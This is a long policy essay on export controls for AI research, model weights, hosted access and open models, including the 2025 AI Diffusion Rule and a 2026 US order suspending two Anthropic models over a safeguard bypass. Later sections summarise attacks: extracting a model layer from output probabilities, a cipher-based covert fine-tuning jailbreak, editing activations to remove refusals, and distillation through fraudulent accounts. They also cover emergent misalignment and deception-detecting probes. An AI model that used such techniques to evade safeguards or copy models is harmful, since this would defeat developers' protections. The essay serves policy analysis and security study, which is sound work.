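President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in September 1985, did not include a grey area between open and classified research. If national security required control over federally funded fundamental research, the government would classify it. Agencies could not restrict unclassified research of this kind "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes". That exception leaves room for export law, but the export regulations exclude fundamental research. In November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, the national security adviser Condoleezza Rice confirmed that the directive was still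 policy.

A researcher can apply the directive without knowing anything about a rival's army, which is an advantage over the Corson conditions. But the directive relies on classification to restrict research, and this suits AI badly. Officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and companies now pay for much of the leading AI research. If a company discovers a dangerous training method with its own money, the government normally can't classify it.

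### The four conditions applied to a training method

The Corson conditions are still worth trying on AI because they concern consequences, which the publication test does not cover. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is a suitable example. A model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In one experiment, the model's average success rate on problems from a US mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%.

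The method easily meets the condition on speed. OpenAI released its first model of this type in September 2024 without publishing the training recipe, and DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later.

It also meets the condition on military or dual use, because a training method is a technique for producing models, which are dual-use. Almost any useful paper on training would meet this condition, so the condition does very little to distinguish one AI paper from another.

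A significant near-term military benefit is more doubtful. The recipient would need to already have a good model, plenty of chips and a supply of problems whose answers a program can check. For target detection, checking answers requires labelled military images, which Liezenga and colleagues found to be scarce. But a program can test whether a cyberattack worked, so an army with a strong cyber unit could benefit within months, while an artillery regiment might not benefit at all.

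The method clearly fails the condition on sources because a company in China published it, so an American restriction would not keep anyone from getting it. The panel's test allows a restriction only when all four conditions hold, so it would leave the method unrestricted.

An improvement that one American company had found and kept secret, however, might meet all four conditions for a few months if its military benefit was large. That company would be the only source until a competitor rediscovered the method or an employee took it elsewhere. A government would have to act before then, and the United States' one attempt to control closed models as a class suggests that this would be difficult.

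### The control on closed model weights

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that rivals were using AI for cyber operations and mass surveillance. It also stated a commercial aim, to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Most of the rule concerned chips, but it added model weights to the Commerce Control List under a new entry, 4E091.

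The category covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the threshold was roughly double the number of operations used to train the most advanced models at the time, so no existing model was affected.

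Exporters would need a licence for every destination. Officials would presume denial unless the recipient and any parent company had their headquarters in the United States or one of 18 favoured places, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan. Recipients from the favoured group could get weights without a licence if they met security standards for storing them and kept them out of countries under a US arms embargo. As Perkins Coie point out, this was the only licence exception for weights. It did not depend on the recipient's purpose, so a Kenyan university that wanted closed weights for a safety test would have faced the same presumption of denial as a Kenyan arms maker.

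The control also applied to models that foreigners trained abroad. Under the text in AGORA's database entry *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), US law covered weights above the threshold if a data centre had produced them with controlled American chips, and it still covered them after further training. The bureau told cloud companies to ask foreign customers who were training such a model whether they meant to export it.

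The drafters softened the deemed-export rule for this category. Companies from the favoured group needed no licence to show weights to their own permanent, regular employees of any nationality, so laboratories could go on hiring foreign engineers. The exemption did not cover visitors, so an outside researcher from most of the world would probably have needed a licence to examine the weights at the company's offices.

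Open weights were exempt because US export rules do not apply to "published" software and technology, and the bureau treated open weights as published, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains. There was also a practical argument based on marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what the recipient could already do by other means. Withholding a closed model adds little safety if an equally good one is free to download. For this reason, the bureau also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open model.

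Oddly, a company could give its weights to the whole world without a licence but needed one to send them to a single university. The treatment of adapted models left another gap, because a closed model built on an open one came under control only if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. Turning an open model into a missile-site detector, as Köksal and Alatan did, takes a tiny fraction of that much training.

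### Non-enforcement and repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a dispute over the rule that grew through the spring. Supporters thought strict controls were necessary to preserve the American lead in computing power and keep military AI from adversaries. Seven Republican senators argued that the rule would burden US companies and push other countries toward cheap Chinese substitutes. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and had begun to rescind it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

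Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether this announcement was itself a rule. GAO's decision of 12 May 2026, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), concluded that it was. GAO reasoned that an agency may choose which cases to pursue, but here officials had suspended the obligations of everyone the existing rule covered. They should therefore have sent the announcement to Congress, which could have voted to overturn it. GAO accepted that the repeal itself was still only a plan.

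Category 4E091 was still law after the decision, and the government had up to five years to pursue a violation, so lawyers at Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it. A laboratory that relied on the announcement risked enforcement if a later administration reversed the decision.

This uncertainty ended on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule and noted that it had never been enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) confirms the removal of category 4E091. Unpublished weights therefore no longer have their own category, though the general end-use controls can still cover them. Because the control never operated, there is no record of how many beneficial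 or dangerous requests it would have blocked.

The new rule controls the chips used for training instead. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 760 high-end chips by the conversion that Perkins Coie used for the 2025 rule. The control applies even if the customer only rents the chips remotely. US officials had not treated remote rental as an export since 2009, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

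The new control also depends on where the customer is headquartered, not on what it is training. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, but not medical or humanitarian work. Officials will review applications case by case, so a Chinese company that wanted 800 chips for disaster mapping might get them, but it would have to wait for a decision, and the rule doesn't guarantee approval.

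### Why a compute threshold measures capability poorly

Officials chose 10^26 operations because they considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance. Heim and Koessler describe the practical advantages of measuring compute in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an outsider can check it roughly from the number of chips and how long they ran. Among general-purpose models that companies build in the same year by similar methods, more compute tends to mean more capability.

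The relationship between training compute and capability changes quickly as methods improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take an eighth of that in two years. To keep controlling the same capability, a regulator would have to repeatedly lower the compute threshold, which would cover many more developers each time.

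DeepSeek's model shows that a highly capable model could fall well below the threshold. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per active weight for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. DeepSeek's base model has 37 billion active weights and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. After reinforcement learning, it rivaled OpenAI's best released model in mathematics and programming. The weights were exempt because they were open, but even if a company had kept them closed, the training compute would have been about one-thirtieth of the threshold.

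Specialised models fall even further below the threshold. By the same rule of thumb, a model the size of OlmoEarth's largest network, with 300 million weights, would have to process about 56 million billion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. No detector for howitzers or missile sites needs anything like that much data. The threshold was aimed at general-purpose models that might help with weapons design or cyberattacks. It could still serve as a first filter for those models, but it is almost useless for deciding whether the university's request is safe.

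### Screening people and institutions

Governments also restrict exports to particular recipients. The US Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and universities that exporters need a licence to supply, often with any item covered by US export rules. Harbin Institute of Technology, a Chinese university with close ties to the military, has been on the list since 2020. Anyone may still send the university a published paper, because the rules do not cover published information.

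Institutions often go further than the law requires. In May 2019, after the United States put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List, the engineering association IEEE barred Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. The rules had not prohibited Huawei employees from reviewing papers intended for publication.

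Research-security guidance is meant to cover collaborations that need no licence but might still help a foreign army. The G7 governments agreed common principles in 2022 and published best practices in 2024. In May 2024 the EU's member states recommended that universities consider the field of research, the partner organisation, the country it is in and their own weak points. They also recommended that universities avoid discrimination and apply the same procedure to every country. British universities can take cases to a government advice team. Britain also runs the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, under which many foreign postgraduates and researchers need a certificate to work in sensitive subjects. This requirement depends first on nationality, and citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt.

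For the damage model, a screener could find out in a few days' work who employs and pays the university's team, whether the team has military customers, and who else could log in to the computer holding the files. This evidence is useful, but the screener would learn much less from it about who will have the model in two years.

Critics object that screening by nationality or employer punishes people for what others might do. Under the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, over alleged failures to disclose links to China, and dropped the case a year later. In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities and found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People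 with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, so the true shares could be lower, but the loss would be serious even if they were half as large.

Losing such people can also damage the security that screening is meant to protect. Qian Xuesen helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on American rocketry during the Second World War. US officials withdrew his security clearance in 1950 on suspicion of communism and deported him in 1955 to China, where he led its missile programme.

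Defenders of screening reply that the danger is real and that a host can rarely discover a visitor's intentions. Joske (2018) estimated in *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* that the Chinese military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers abroad since 2007, some of whom hid their employer. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to assist intelligence work, so even a visitor who arrives with no plan to pass on technology could come under pressure to do so later.

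Joske's evidence supports screening visitors by employer much more than by nationality. An employer's military work is directly relevant to what will happen to a model, while citizenship groups a few military scientists with a very large number of civilian ones. An employer check will miss people who lie about where they work. A nationality rule would catch some of them, but it would also refuse nearly everyone else from the same country and miss an intermediary with a different passport. Limiting what a visitor can copy seems a better way to handle the remaining risk than excluding the visitor.

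### A withheld result and an advised team

Suppose the laboratory is American and discovers how to train a damage detector with a tenth of the usual labelled images. As long as the researchers intend to publish the method, US regulations treat it as fundamental research, which is not subject to export control. Once the laboratory decides to keep the method secret in order to sell it, export control applies, although the method's military value has not changed.

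The laboratory could still send the method to most countries without a licence, because no list entry covers it. It would need one for a recipient on the Entity List or for a forbidden end use. The Wassenaar exemptions would not apply, since the method has a practical aim and is not public. So the laboratory may post the method online, where Harbin's engineers can read it, but may not email it to Harbin alone without a licence. This distinction makes some sense, because publication also helps everyone else, including people working on defences, while a private transfer gives one recipient an advantage.

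The rule works badly for research access. If the university asks to test the secret method and the laboratory agrees on condition of confidentiality, that condition restricts publication, so the exclusion does not apply. A laboratory that shares the method with one recipient under a contract therefore faces more legal risk than one that publishes it.

Now suppose the researchers publish the method, and two of them also advise a foreign team that is adapting it to find artillery. The paper is exempt nearly everywhere, but the advice may not be. If the advisers explain only what is in the paper, US dual-use rules would not normally treat the explanation as controlled technology. But if they add unpublished know-how, they are releasing technology that the exemption does not cover.

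American advisers also face rules on conduct that apply even when the information is public. Akin Gump describe guidance from May 2025 under which a US person may need a licence for any "support" that helps train a model for a Chinese company, if they know the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The US arms rules go further, and an American generally needs State Department approval to help foreigners develop or use a military item, even if all the information involved is public. Fitting the published detector to a howitzer's fire-control system would very likely count. A European adviser who did the same work and passed on only public information would be exempt from the EU's technical-assistance rule, but might still be restricted by national arms law.

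These controls separate the paper from the advice better than the publication test could, but they depend heavily on what the adviser knows. The adviser may never find out that a foreign team at a civilian university also takes money from the army. US law does not excuse people who deliberately avoid learning the truth, but an adviser who asks and is told a convincing lie has probably committed no offence, even though the army still gets the help.

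## Whether access to a hosted model counts as a transfer

Anyone with an account can get advice from a hosted model, and until 2026 American export law mostly did not restrict such services. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide that evening.

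### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems monitored each conversation and blocked requests that looked like preparation for a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer of these blocks and was available only to a small number of partner organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

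Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Americans lost access too because the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

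The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that an annex to the letter listed the partners and that the department had weighed "diversion risks" before exempting them. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but the letter did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News (2026).

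Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. A set of American organisations regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working with the government on access for other partners, including foreign ones. So officials kept some influence over who could use Mythos 5 even after the formal requirement ended.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's version, in which Anthropic refused a request to fix a grave flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only minor weaknesses, which less capable public models could also find. It still trained a new safeguard, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.

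One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind the export regulations (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5*, 2026). The department withdrew the order a week after the suit, so the court has little left to vacate, and the legal question may stay open until another company receives a similar letter.

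### Whether using a model releases its technology

The department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. These letters take effect at once and need no public consultation. Officials have often used them to stop chip sales to specific Chinese customers, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

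To defend the order, the department would have to show that letting someone use a model releases technology, that the model is technology the department may control, and that the risk of military-intelligence use justifies a rule covering every foreigner.

The claim about release conflicts with what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told companies for years. BIS (2009) advised that renting out computing capacity is not subject to the export regulations, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore doesn't have to ask about nationality. It still needs a licence if it knows that the service will directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries.

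In a 2011 opinion, BIS reasoned that a cloud provider makes no deemed export when its foreign network administrators see controlled files stored by customers, because the provider is not the exporter of those files (quoted by Export Law Blog). BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) covered customers who run a program on an American server without downloading it. The bureau found no export of software, even when the customers were foreign governments and the program was a restricted type of encryption software. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies have relied heavily on the three opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when the order came.

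But the opinions fit hosted AI less well than they might seem to. The 2009 customers brought their own data, and the provider couldn't see which program they ran, whereas an AI company supplies the model, which may write something the customer did not know. The 2014 opinion also includes the reservation that "there may be export of technology in this context". The 2011 opinion is little help with Anthropic's own engineers, because the weights they work on belong to the company, not to a customer.

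Rozenshtein describes a narrower theory that avoids most of these problems. The control list includes some tools for cyberattacks, so an answer explaining how to build one could itself be technology, and the company would clearly have released it to the person who asked. This seems a better argument than the one in the letter, but it would justify blocking only certain answers to foreigners, not all of them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a blog essay, points out that the letter named the models but no category of answers. It adds that users have at most potential access to answers the model has not yet written, and that the bureau said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release.

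The government could also argue that access amounts to release because users can train a new model on the hosted model's answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer runs a translated version called object code. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule covers only source code. The essay argues that the possibility of copying a model through its answers should likewise not make access a release.

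The analogy fits the text of the rule well but the facts less well, because copying a model from its answers can be fairly cheap. Copying still takes many answers, so the risk would be a much better reason to limit the number of answers a user can get than to stop a Canadian paralegal from asking a first question.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the department the power it assumed it already had by letting the bureau regulate remote access to items under its jurisdiction. The bill was still pending when the order came. Mayer Brown takes it as a sign that the bureau needed more authority. The bill suggests this but doesn't prove it, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that already exists. Even under the Act, the department would have to show that the model was an item it could control.

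### Whether the model is controlled, and for whom

Loveless makes the basic case for control in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that export law has always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability it exists to govern. The weights easily fit this description. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control limited to the weights would mostly affect foreign employees, including researchers who might be needed to repair the safeguards.

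The letter instead treated the whole model as controlled technology, which Mayer Brown believes the department had never done before. The firm notes that information counts as technology only if someone needs it to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify that item. Category 4E091, which was still in the regulations in June though nobody enforced it, covered only model weights.

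Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exemption for published software. If using Fable 5 amounts to receiving the technology, then the technology was arguably already public, because almost anyone could open an account; if it does not, Anthropic exported nothing. The department might answer that the service was never public in the legal sense, because Anthropic's terms of use restrict what customers do with it. The argument that the technology was already public does not extend to Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

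The letter also relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process the law requires for using this power. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. This second question is about marginal risk, because an order against one company does little good if a foreign intelligence service can get the same help from another.

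The rule on military intelligence was an odd basis for a worldwide order, because it covers intelligence units from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that public reports of the models' offensive abilities gave the department some factual grounds for fearing use by military intelligence, but found no precedent for extending the requirement to every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

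The department's best defence of the order's breadth is probably that a ban limited to a few nationalities would be easy to evade, because an intelligence officer can open an account through a front company in any country. But the officer could also evade a ban on all foreigners by recruiting an American. And since Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans, the order in effect cut off everyone for two weeks, including people repairing software as well as anyone attacking it. The university with the damage model would also have lost access if its supplier had received such a letter.

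An order could be narrower and more predictable. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in its temporary holding category, as it did in 2020 for software that trains neural networks on satellite images. Other companies could then check their models against the description before release.

### The November rule on remote computing

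In November 2026 the bureau regulated remote access to computing power. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting machines in third countries. The licence requirement applies to the export or transfer of the chips, so the bureau avoided the dispute over Fable 5 and did not have to argue that using a computer from abroad is an export.

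The requirement can also apply after the chips have arrived. Morrison Foerster explain that a data centre that bought chips for local customers may need a licence before it switches to serving a Chinese customer. Centres already providing large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect if they want to continue. The bureau adds together the computing power of sites that function as one, so operators cannot avoid the rule's threshold by spreading the work across them.

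The rule hardly affects ordinary use of a hosted model. A foreign officer who asks an American chatbot a few hundred questions would use far too little computing power to reach the threshold. Whether the answers transfer a capability is as unsettled as it was in June.

### What each level of access permits

A company can offer several degrees of access to a model without releasing its weights. In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, a language model that customers could query but not download. Toby Shevlane named this approach and gave a rationale for it in *Structured Access* (2022), which proposed that developers let outsiders use a model under technical and contractual limits on changing or copying it. The aim was to give developers an option between publishing a model and withholding it.

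In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (2023), Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager reviewed published safety studies and interviewed researchers. They found that limited access often held research back, but that needs varied greatly from project to project. They recommended giving each project the least access it needs for its purpose. This is also a sensible starting point for a foreign request, since every extra degree of access lets the recipient do more.

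**Text queries.** With queries alone, a researcher can measure how often a model errs, refuses dangerous requests or treats groups of people differently. With the damage model, a researcher can upload pictures and check the maps against inspected houses. An army can also use the answers to write software, summarise intercepted messages or find weaknesses in a network. The provider can log every request and close the account. For Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards.

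Withdrawing access stops future use, as the June shutdown showed, but the provider cannot take back a program the model has already written. An army that built its planning around a foreign hosted model could lose it in an evening, perhaps on the first day of a war, so a prudent commander would not depend on it.

A damage model's output probabilities are its estimates of how likely each building is to be damaged or undamaged. The university can test whether these estimates are reliable by comparing them with the actual damage. If a third of the buildings rated 90% likely to be damaged turn out to be intact, rescuers should trust the map less. An artillery unit could use the same probabilities to decide which buildings to check with a drone.

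Probabilities also leak information about the model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, describes an attack that uses them to recover a language model's last layer. That layer multiplies a fairly short list of *h* internal numbers by a grid of weights, *W*, to produce a score for every word in a much larger vocabulary. However many sets of scores an attacker collects, they can vary in only *h* independent ways. Counting those ways reveals *h*, and further algebra recovers *W* up to a change of coordinates. The attack cost under $20 for two of OpenAI's smaller models. It recovered only one layer of many, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make it harder.

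**Fine-tuning.** Some providers let customers train a hosted model further while the provider keeps the resulting weights, which allows experiments on how training goes wrong. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The new model then gave hostile or deceptive answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, a result that querying the original model could not have revealed.

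Fine-tuning could also turn a damage detector into a howitzer detector, so the military gain is much larger than with queries. The provider can inspect the training examples and delete the tuned model later, but inspection can fail with text. In *Covert Malicious Finetuning* (2024), Danny Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 a cipher using examples that each looked harmless. The model then obeyed harmful requests written in the cipher 99% of the time. Howitzers in a set of satellite pictures would be harder to hide if someone at the laboratory inspected the pictures.

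Activations are the intermediate numbers that a model computes between input and output. Researchers study them to find information that the model represents but that does not appear in its output. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a simple detector on the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3. It caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a setting that raised false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research facility, already lets researchers run such experiments remotely on large open models, so they can use the method without holding the weights themselves.

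Sharing a closed model's raw activations comes close to giving the weights away. Suppose a layer turns 4,000 numbers into 4,000 others by multiplying them by a grid of 16 million weights. Each piece of text supplies 4,000 equations, so 4,000 sufficiently different pieces supply 16 million, which is enough to solve for every weight. A provider can prevent this by running the researcher's analysis on its own machines and returning only the result, such as a deception score. It should also watch for unusually large downloads, because an attacker has to extract at least as many numbers as there are weights. A user who is allowed to edit activations as well as read them could switch off the model's tendency to refuse, which would help an army as much as a safety researcher.

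**Full weights.** A recipient with the weights can do all of this research, but can also adapt the model for war, and the developer can neither log that use nor withdraw access. Stephen Casper and colleagues, in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), argue that serious auditors need to see inside a model, but they do not conclude that auditors need their own copy. They can work on the developer's premises or through a restricted remote connection.

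*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), by Jacob Charnock and colleagues, tries to turn these distinctions into terms that regulators and contract drafters could use. It proposes three levels of access, from queries with minimal documentation to full internal access with comprehensive information. It treats testing time separately, because an evaluator with a week may miss dangers that one with two months would find. The levels describe what an evaluator needs to reach a reliable verdict. To use them, an export official would also need a second scale for what an army could do with the same access.

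Queries that return probabilities would be enough for the university to test the damage model on local housing. If the model performed poorly, the laboratory could fine-tune it on the university's pictures and keep the new version on its own server. But rescuers may have no internet connection after an earthquake. A copy on a laptop would then be far more useful than an account, and the university would be asking for the weights.

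### Trusted-access programmes

AI companies have begun to vary access by customer as well as by level. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, gives people who verify their identity fewer refusals on security work. Anthropic's similar program, Project Glasswing, offered Mythos 5 to selected partners. Mayer Brown reports that on the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer released new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

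These programmes improve on the June order by screening organisations, whose work is usually more informative than a person's nationality. The exemption for partners' foreign employees followed the same logic. A bank's Indian-born security engineer could use Mythos 5 because the bank had passed screening, and the bank would presumably be responsible for any misuse.

Outsiders can't tell how a customer qualifies for access. The partners that got Mythos 5 back in June were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. A hospital network in Kenya has the same need to repair its software, but it had no published criteria to meet and no one to appeal to. Companies may also favour large customers for commercial reasons. If two governments ran such programmes with private lists, each would probably admit its own friends, and they would seldom agree on an applicant.

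Anthropic has proposed part of a common test, though for a different purpose. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a way to score techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. A technique scores higher if it gives capabilities beyond existing tools, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to turn into a real attack, or is easy to find. The first criterion amounts to marginal risk. An export official reviewing a request for access could likewise ask what the customer could do with the model that it could not do with the tools it already has. A test can measure this, though officials and companies might still disagree on the answer, as they did over Fable 5.

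### Copying a model through its answers

A customer gains lasting capability from hosted access mainly through distillation, in which the customer sends the model many questions, stores the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. Closing the account afterwards does not affect the second model.

This can work better than training the second model independently. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried two ways of improving a public model with 32 billion weights. The model scored 47% on a US mathematics competition after reinforcement learning alone, and 72.6% when it was instead trained on answers from DeepSeek's much larger model. DeepSeek owned both the larger model and the answers, but the procedure would be similar for someone who had bought the answers.

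However, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that small public models trained on ChatGPT's replies copied its confident style but gained little in factual accuracy. The two findings are compatible because a student model cannot learn a large number of facts from a limited set of replies, but if it already has most of the knowledge, worked solutions can teach it to use that knowledge. An army with a good open model would therefore gain more from distillation than one starting with a weak model.

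The volume of questions can be large enough to notice. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which many honest programmers would exceed. Limits on individual accounts would have done little to stop the collection, so the company had to look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment details and near-identical questions. It found the campaigns only after they had collected a great deal.

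Small, specialised models are harder to protect in this way. Tribhuvanesh Orekondy and colleagues, in *Knockoff Nets* (2019), made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-recognition service with about $30 worth of queries. Köksal and Alatan used GPT-4o so lightly for their missile-site detector that no provider could distinguish their use from a student's project by volume alone. The university could probably copy the hosted damage model too, just by keeping the maps from an honest test.

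The capability a copy transfers depends on what the hosted model can do. A copy of the damage model would mark collapsed buildings, and an army could keep using it to assess its strikes for years after the laboratory closed the account. It would not find howitzers until someone trained it on pictures of howitzers, which the laboratory never supplied. Copying a general-purpose model is more serious, because its answers can cover almost any military task that someone can put into words. A limit on queries is therefore more useful for a general model with rare abilities than for the damage model. For the damage model, the laboratory should assume that a determined customer will end up with a copy and decide on that basis whether to open the account.

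## Published research and open model weights

If the laboratory published the weights online, that customer wouldn't even have to make a copy. The university could run the model on a laptop after an earthquake, and any artillery regiment could run it too. US export rules would require no licence for either download, because they don't cover published software. Scientists and security officials have argued over this treatment of public knowledge since long before AI. Both sides rely on several premises, some much better supported than others.

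### The argument for openness

UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science, which member states adopted in 2021, calls on governments to make publications, data, software and source code freely available so that anyone can check and reuse them. Governments may restrict access for national security and a few other reasons, provided the restriction is justified and proportionate. The Recommendation isn't binding and each government judges proportionality for itself, so, like the A Coruña text, it gives an official little help with a particular request.

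Public code and open weights let outsiders find faults. Risso and colleagues could test the competition-winning networks on Mariupol because the winners' code was public, and the researchers who trained a deception detector on Llama 3.3 needed a model whose activations they could read. But the developer of a hosted model can correct a fault for every user in a day, while people who downloaded the weights keep the faulty version until they replace it. Much of the same scrutiny could also come from researchers whom the developer gives restricted access on its own machines.

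Poorer states and universities depend on open models because they can't train their own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in which only 39 countries hosted public cloud-computing regions, and only 30 of those had the chips that large models need. A country without such chips can still download a small model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. Otherwise it must rely on a hosted model that a foreign government can switch off, as happened in June 2026. For universities, this is probably the best argument for openness, although Gomes concedes that running someone else's model cheaply doesn't give a country the capacity to train one.

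Gomes also argues that restriction drives users to channels nobody monitors. Most of the evidence for this is about chips. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia processors in about eight months. The case shows how badly some buyers want chips, but it is weak evidence of what a university would do if it couldn't download a damage model.

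Another premise is that secrecy rarely lasts, and the history of cryptography has examples for and against it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals agency GCHQ, devised a secret method of public-key encryption in 1973, and three researchers at MIT published essentially the same method in 1977. But IBM researchers who found a powerful way to attack ciphers in 1974 kept quiet about it after talking to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American equivalent of GCHQ, and academics didn't publish it until about 1990. AI methods seem to spread faster than either. OpenAI's unpublished method for building reasoning models kept it ahead of DeepSeek's open release by about four months, though even a lead that short can be useful if someone uses it to prepare a defence.

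Rivals also publish model weights. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that the leading ones are only four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks. According to an essay in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, Chinese open models accounted for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter in 2026, up from under 2% of traffic in late 2024. OpenRouter passes customers' requests to whichever model they choose, and its customers may be unusually sensitive to price, so the share elsewhere could be much lower.

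This premise depends on a policy that Beijing could change. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) quotes a July 2026 speech in which Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing but also for "security and controllability". A week later, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that China was apparently considering export restrictions that would cover open weights. If China closed its models, an American restriction would deny other armies much more than it would now.

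### The argument for restriction

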